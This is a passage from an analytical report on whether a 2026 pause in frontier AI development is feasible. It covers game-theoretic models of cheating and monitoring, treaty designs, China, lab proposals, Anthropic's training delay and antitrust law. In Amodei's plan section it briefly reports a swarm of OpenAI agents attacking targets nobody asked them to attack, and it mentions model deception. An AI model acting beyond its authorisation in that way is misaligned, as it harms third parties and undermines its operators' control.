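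The model also implies that a refusal by the follower would make surprisingly little difference in the first year. It covers a period in which AI systems go from automating programming work in AI research to outperforming top human experts in every field, and it assumes an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race through it. A 12-month pause lowers this to 29 percent if only the leader pauses, and to 27 percent if the follower does too. The follower's participation matters after that, because the leader cannot pause alone for more than 12 months without losing its lead, whereas a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 percent. These figures assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's programme. Without that assumption, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is still 79 percent.

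A leader facing a holdout could also slow down instead of stopping. In Gan's simple version, the follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. Parrack argues on similar grounds that the United States could match Chinese research speed with a fraction of its own compute and use the rest for safety and security. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei as reaching much the same conclusion, that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. These arguments support a slowdown rather than the stop FLI asked for.

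### How long a joint pause could last

Suppose both countries agree to pause, but each could cheat in secret. Gan gives a country 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats and the other fails to respond in time, 1 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Like the harsher version of the two-lab game, this rewards cheating unless something deters it. If a country is caught cheating in time, both race and it gets 1 instead of 3.2. If the chance of being caught in time is *q*, cheating yields 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average, which equals the 2.5 from keeping the agreement when *q* is about 32 percent.

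Discovery helps only if the other country still has time to restart its programme before the cheat overtakes it. The less time there is, the more monitoring it takes to reach 32 percent. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, which is the difference in payoff between cooperating and racing. At the cost Gan chose, 1.5 buys enough monitoring if the other country has at least 6.9 months to respond.

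The follower's catch-up time shrinks even if both countries comply fully. They keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret programme that begins in the second year has more compute than one that begins in the first. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. It drops below 6.9 months in month 18.9, and from then on the burden of the necessary monitoring outweighs the benefit of the agreement.

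The example assumes a planned 36-month pause, an immediate restart once someone discovers cheating, and a fixed 12 months for the follower to respond if the leader cheats. Gan says there is no evidence for choosing the values placed on survival and control, which determine most of the payoffs. Changing the inputs moves the date a lot.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
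|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has the leader's compute and gains nothing from diffusion | Never starts |

The model's mechanism is more convincing than the exact month it gives. The mechanism suggests that a long pause should restrict building new data centres as well as training, which FLI did not ask for. It also suggests that a six-month pause is fairly safe from this problem, because a follower that needs 12 months cannot catch up before the pause expires, even if nobody notices it cheating. Deterrence is weak in this model, however, because a country that cheats anyway has a 68 percent chance of getting away with it.

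Gan's results imply that if nobody can win an AI race, as FLI claims, a pause agreement would need some penalty other than the threat to resume racing. When Gan puts the scenario's 80 percent risk of catastrophe into the game, the leader would rather stay paused than resume racing if another party breaks out, so its threat deters nobody. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and the agreement then works from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

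### Two ways to handle outsiders

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) design their treaty to leave no holdouts. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The United States and China would therefore start the agreement, each with a veto, and press all other countries to join. Members could not train models with more than 10^24 FLOP and would have to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000) in a monitored site.

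Countries outside the agreement would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. If they tried to build superintelligence anyway, they would face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps this provision and describes the operations as narrow and targeted. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters, and it could still become a target afterwards.

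Such pressure might work on a small country, but it is hard to imagine it working on the United States or China. The draft offers no real solution if either refuses, because the treaty starts with both as members. The researchers say the political will does not exist, so they outline a staged start. In the first stage, the two governments make a joint declaration and begin tracking chips. In the second, they set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information about their most important systems and give notice of large training runs. Limits on training come only in the third stage.

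Finke (2026) describes a less coercive design in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO sign, that the United States leads China by about seven months, and that some weaker countries stay outside. The limit would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If extraordinary events occurred, a member could withdraw by giving four months' notice.

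Finke chose four months for the withdrawal clause because of non-members. If a non-member acquired enough chips to train at the limit and began building a data centre, members would need to be free of their commitments before it was finished, and the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. If no non-member were capable of this, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

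The notice period could also weaken the agreement between members. If a country had to wait four months before responding to a fellow member's cheating, Gan's catch-up time would have to be at least 10.9 months instead of 6.9. It falls below 10.9 months in about the fourth month of the pause. An agreement with Finke's clause would therefore need a separate, much faster procedure for breaches.

### Would China join?

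A joint pause would leave China in second place, because halting training would not remove the American advantage in compute, which Parrack puts at about nine to one. Chinese officials therefore have stronger reasons for suspicion than the European biologists of 1974 had. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that limit its supply of chips. Chinese officials could easily see this as an offer of restraint on terms that keep China behind.

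China might also sign and cheat. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into the country. Even 100,000 is about 17 times the number needed for a training run of GPT-4's size over 100 days, and inspectors could not use sellers' records to find those chips. In Gan's model, cooperation would also end sooner if the leader could expect 55 percent of the control in an open race instead of 50 percent, because the follower would gain less from the agreement. It would last until month 10.8 instead of month 18.9.

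A country that is losing ground, however, has something to gain from a freeze. 祁 describes an American lead that is growing again as American companies make their models harder to copy. Some prominent people in Chinese AI also worry about the danger itself. Finke notes that leading figures from China and the United States signed a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their signatures do not bind the Chinese government, but they may make the subject safer for officials to raise.

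The two governments have also taken a practical step. In September 2026, during a Chinese state visit to Washington, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline resembles the secure channels in the second stage of Scher and colleagues' plan. Each side would use it to report accidents after they happen, but it would not limit anyone's training. Advance notice of large training runs, which is part of the same stage, would be much more useful for a pause, because each government could compare the other's declarations with what its own intelligence services saw.

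## Could companies agree to a pause, or governments impose one?

FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop by themselves, which goes much further than a hotline for accidents. In 2023 neither the labs nor the governments did what FLI asked. By late 2026 the heads of several leading labs were saying they wanted to slow down, and their efforts have revealed the obstacles to doing so.

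### The response in 2023

Altman answered the letter in April 2023, at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. In May he told a US Senate hearing that the company had no plans to start within six months. If this was true, OpenAI was already going to do much of what FLI had asked, for its own reasons. But Altman described this as a plan and did not promise it, and he was talking only about a model called GPT-5. He also said that OpenAI was doing other work on top of GPT-4. Nobody outside the company could check any of this, so a rival that feared OpenAI had no reason to relax.

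No other leading lab announced a pause. A year later, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, FLI's own review, wrote that the companies had, "if anything", sped up. He welcomed what governments had done since. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed a declaration at the first global AI Safety Summit, and the European Parliament had passed the AI Act. None of these measures stopped a training run. Aguirre concluded that safety would "have to be imposed from the outside", which largely gives up on FLI's first route, a voluntary pause by the companies.

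According to Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, published in the spring of 2023, no federal or state body in the United States had clear legal authority to order a moratorium. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, exists partly to make companies compete, but under a moratorium it would be telling them to stop and restart together. Congress has wider powers, but a company might argue that the First Amendment protects its right to train a model on data it obtained lawfully. Brookings called that argument good but untested and expected an immediate court challenge to any moratorium. A challenge could defeat a six-month pause, since a judge might suspend the order for most of that time while hearing the case.

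Brookings also argued that the government would have to rely on companies to certify their own compliance, and that cheating would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower, because data and computing power are easy to get. That was too pessimistic about the largest training runs but fair for 2023, when no government had inspectors or a register of chips. The commentary was also right that a fight over extending the pause would begin well before it expired.

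### The labs ask for a slowdown

Three years later, people at the leading labs began to state conditions much like FLI's. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They expected Anthropic to do so if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check one another. Favaro and Clark added that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", which FLI had left out.

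This is how a lab would talk in the version of the two-lab game with the 2, where it would stop if the others stopped, but not alone. Favaro and Clark wrote that a single lab could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who was in front. But the offer is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do, because the company gives up nothing until someone builds the means of verification. Anthropic noted that earlier arms control regimes took decades to build and that there isn't that much time.

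Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed. This was evidently the petition about competitive pressure mentioned earlier, for which Axios reported 1,200 signatures. The signatories included Amodei, Clark and Kaplan from Anthropic and Pachocki from OpenAI, and both companies endorsed the letter. No head of those labs had signed FLI's letter.

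Critics replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves, one of several complaints collected in The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Each lab could stop its own work, but that doesn't address its fear of being overtaken by labs that continue. The complaint is reasonable when applied to the industry as a whole, since a handful of companies could in principle agree to stop together.

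The signatories also wanted much less than FLI had wanted. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who signed, said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*). On that reading, the letter is a call to limit acceleration, and a lab could comply while training larger models than ever.

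### Amodei's plan

In September Amodei turned the idea into a three-step plan. Companies would first accept embedded evaluators, which Anthropic did without waiting for others. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei gave two reasons for acting now: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

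Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, did not. In *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, Hoffman (2026) compared the idea to the oil producers' cartel and wrote that Zuckerberg wanted no part of such an arrangement. Some Meta employees had signed the July letter. If Meta could train frontier models, its refusal would leave a holdout inside the United States at the plan's second step.

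Amodei wrote that a pause in 2023, when FLI called for one, "made little sense" because the labs would have had nothing useful to do with the time. In his view, models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He thinks today's models give researchers plenty to study.

This may be right about alignment research, but FLI also wanted to use the pause for work that did not depend on how capable the models were. In 2023, governments could have started a register of chips and companies could have agreed on what an outside auditor may see, all without pausing training. A government that had begun in March 2023 might by now have several of the verification methods that Scher and Thiergart expected to take years to develop. A pause is hard to verify today in large part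 because these tools are missing.

In November, Amodei called a pause both infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic had said in June that it expected to stop if other developers verifiably did, so he presumably doubted that they ever would. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would use the time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development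 to safety work, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

Anthropic, a leading developer, has held back a large training run for safety reasons, which is the closest any lab has come to what FLI asked for. The six-week pause is less than a quarter as long as FLI's six-month minimum. If Anthropic's American rivals are three months behind and keep working at the same speed, six weeks would use up about half its lead. The actual loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models in the meantime.

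Outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic gave up. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and be moving to later stages of training anyway, "as part of a natural cycle". Another replied that an employee would probably expose a deception on that scale. Confirming a delay is harder than checking whether a run is under way, because an inspector also needs evidence of what the company would otherwise have done. Anthropic had not published a November start date before it announced the delay on November 30. METR, working inside the company, could perhaps settle the question by reading its earlier plans.

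Anthropic has also committed to waiting 14 days before it lets any new model help build its successors. This looks like a first version of the "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement that Amodei wants in law. If a generation of models took three months, the wait would lengthen the cycle by about 15 percent, provided that older models could not do the same work in the meantime. They can do much of it, so the delay is probably smaller. The wait may be more valuable as time to test the new model.

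### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

Each company may slow down on its own for any reason, but agreeing with a competitor to slow down could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies compete by improving their products as well as by cutting prices, so an agreement to improve them more slowly can harm customers much as an agreement to charge more can. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled without admitting that they had.

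A good motive may not protect labs from antitrust law if they agree to pause. In many cases courts apply a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. Public safety does not fit easily into that comparison. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

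On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, alleging an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and an injunction. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements, contains no leaked emails and does not accuse the companies of faking their concern about safety. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew the legal risk.

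The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies agreed to slow down, not just that they talked about safety. Altman's and Musk's approval of an essay may not be enough. But the suit shows a conflict between FLI's conditions and the law, because a pause has to be public to reassure the other labs, and a public exchange of promises is exactly what a plaintiff needs to prove an agreement. It would be legally safer for each lab to promise separately, whatever the others do, but a lab that is afraid of its rivals will not make that promise.

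Amodei's narrow waiver is one option. The industry seems to have wanted a wider one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. The term "moat-digging" suggests that the administration saw the request as an attempt by the leading companies to keep competitors out.

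Most antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from the agencies. The Justice Department can tell companies in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, and the Federal Trade Commission can give advisory opinions. One expert thought that ordinary analysis could handle legitimate cooperation and that prompt answers from the agencies might help, but warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

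Guidance would make it easier for labs to share test methods or agree on what evaluators should check. It has a serious gap for a pause, because a business review letter does not stop private plaintiffs from suing. The four consumers could have brought their case even if the Justice Department had approved every conversation. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might work better. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence, and the government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government could apply it to an AI slowdown only if the president wanted one.

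### Should companies set their own pace?

Karpf objects to any pause that companies agree among themselves. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, so he does not want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A joint slowdown would tend to preserve the companies' existing ranking. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

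The suspicion would be reasonable even if every executive were sincere, because outsiders cannot tell whether a limit the companies choose is there for safety or for convenience. Anthropic's delay is somewhat better evidence of good faith than its proposals, because a leading company gains from a freeze that binds everyone and loses from one that binds only itself. But the delay leaves all the important decisions with the company, including what safety standard it has to meet by January and whether it has met it.

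Amodei accepts much of this. In June he argued that government should be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay outlines legislation that would, among other things, block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to ABC News. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, he says this federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, so that states could go further. Such a power would come close to FLI's moratorium, but it would apply to one model at a time. It would also have the trigger and end point that FLI's proposal lacked, since it would take effect when a model reached a threshold without matching safety improvements and last until the developer had caught up.

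### What governments have done

The Trump administration has so far preferred to rely on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor assesses it, and an independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers.

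Zuckerberg wanted no part of a cartel, but he could sign the accord because it does not ask anyone to train less. It also creates no legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and also notes a vague reference to future laws. The outside audits could help with a later pause, because auditors who already know a company's training systems would notice a forbidden run sooner.

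No American law in force expressly lets an official order a halt to training. Biden's executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains. The European Commission can restrict a model's sale in the European Union or have it withdrawn. That might deter a company from training a model it could not sell there, but the AI Act contains no express power to stop the training. The Chinese government probably needs no special law to stop a company in China from training a model.

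Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI…* (2026) objects that the ban would cover existing systems, which FLI had deliberately left alone. The bill would solve the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It would not apply to developers abroad, and the First Amendment argument that Brookings raised in 2023 is still untested.

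Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. This ban would be closer to Amodei's proposed speed limit, although the speed limit would slow self-improvement rather than forbid it.

The table scores the main responses on FLI's three conditions and on whether anyone can enforce them. The accord gets some credit for its audits, although it contains no pause to audit.

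| Response | Public | Verifiable | All key actors | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's statements on GPT-5, 2023 | Yes | No | No, OpenAI only | No |
| Anthropic's delay, 2026 | Yes, but only once the planned start had slipped | Not yet; METR might be able to confirm it | No, Anthropic only | No |
| White House accord, 2026 | Yes | Partly; outside auditors would check safety controls | The leading American developers, but no Chinese ones | No |
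| Sanders-Casar bill, 2026 | Yes | Unclear; a new department would probably have to build the checks | Only developers within reach of American law | Yes, if Congress passes it |
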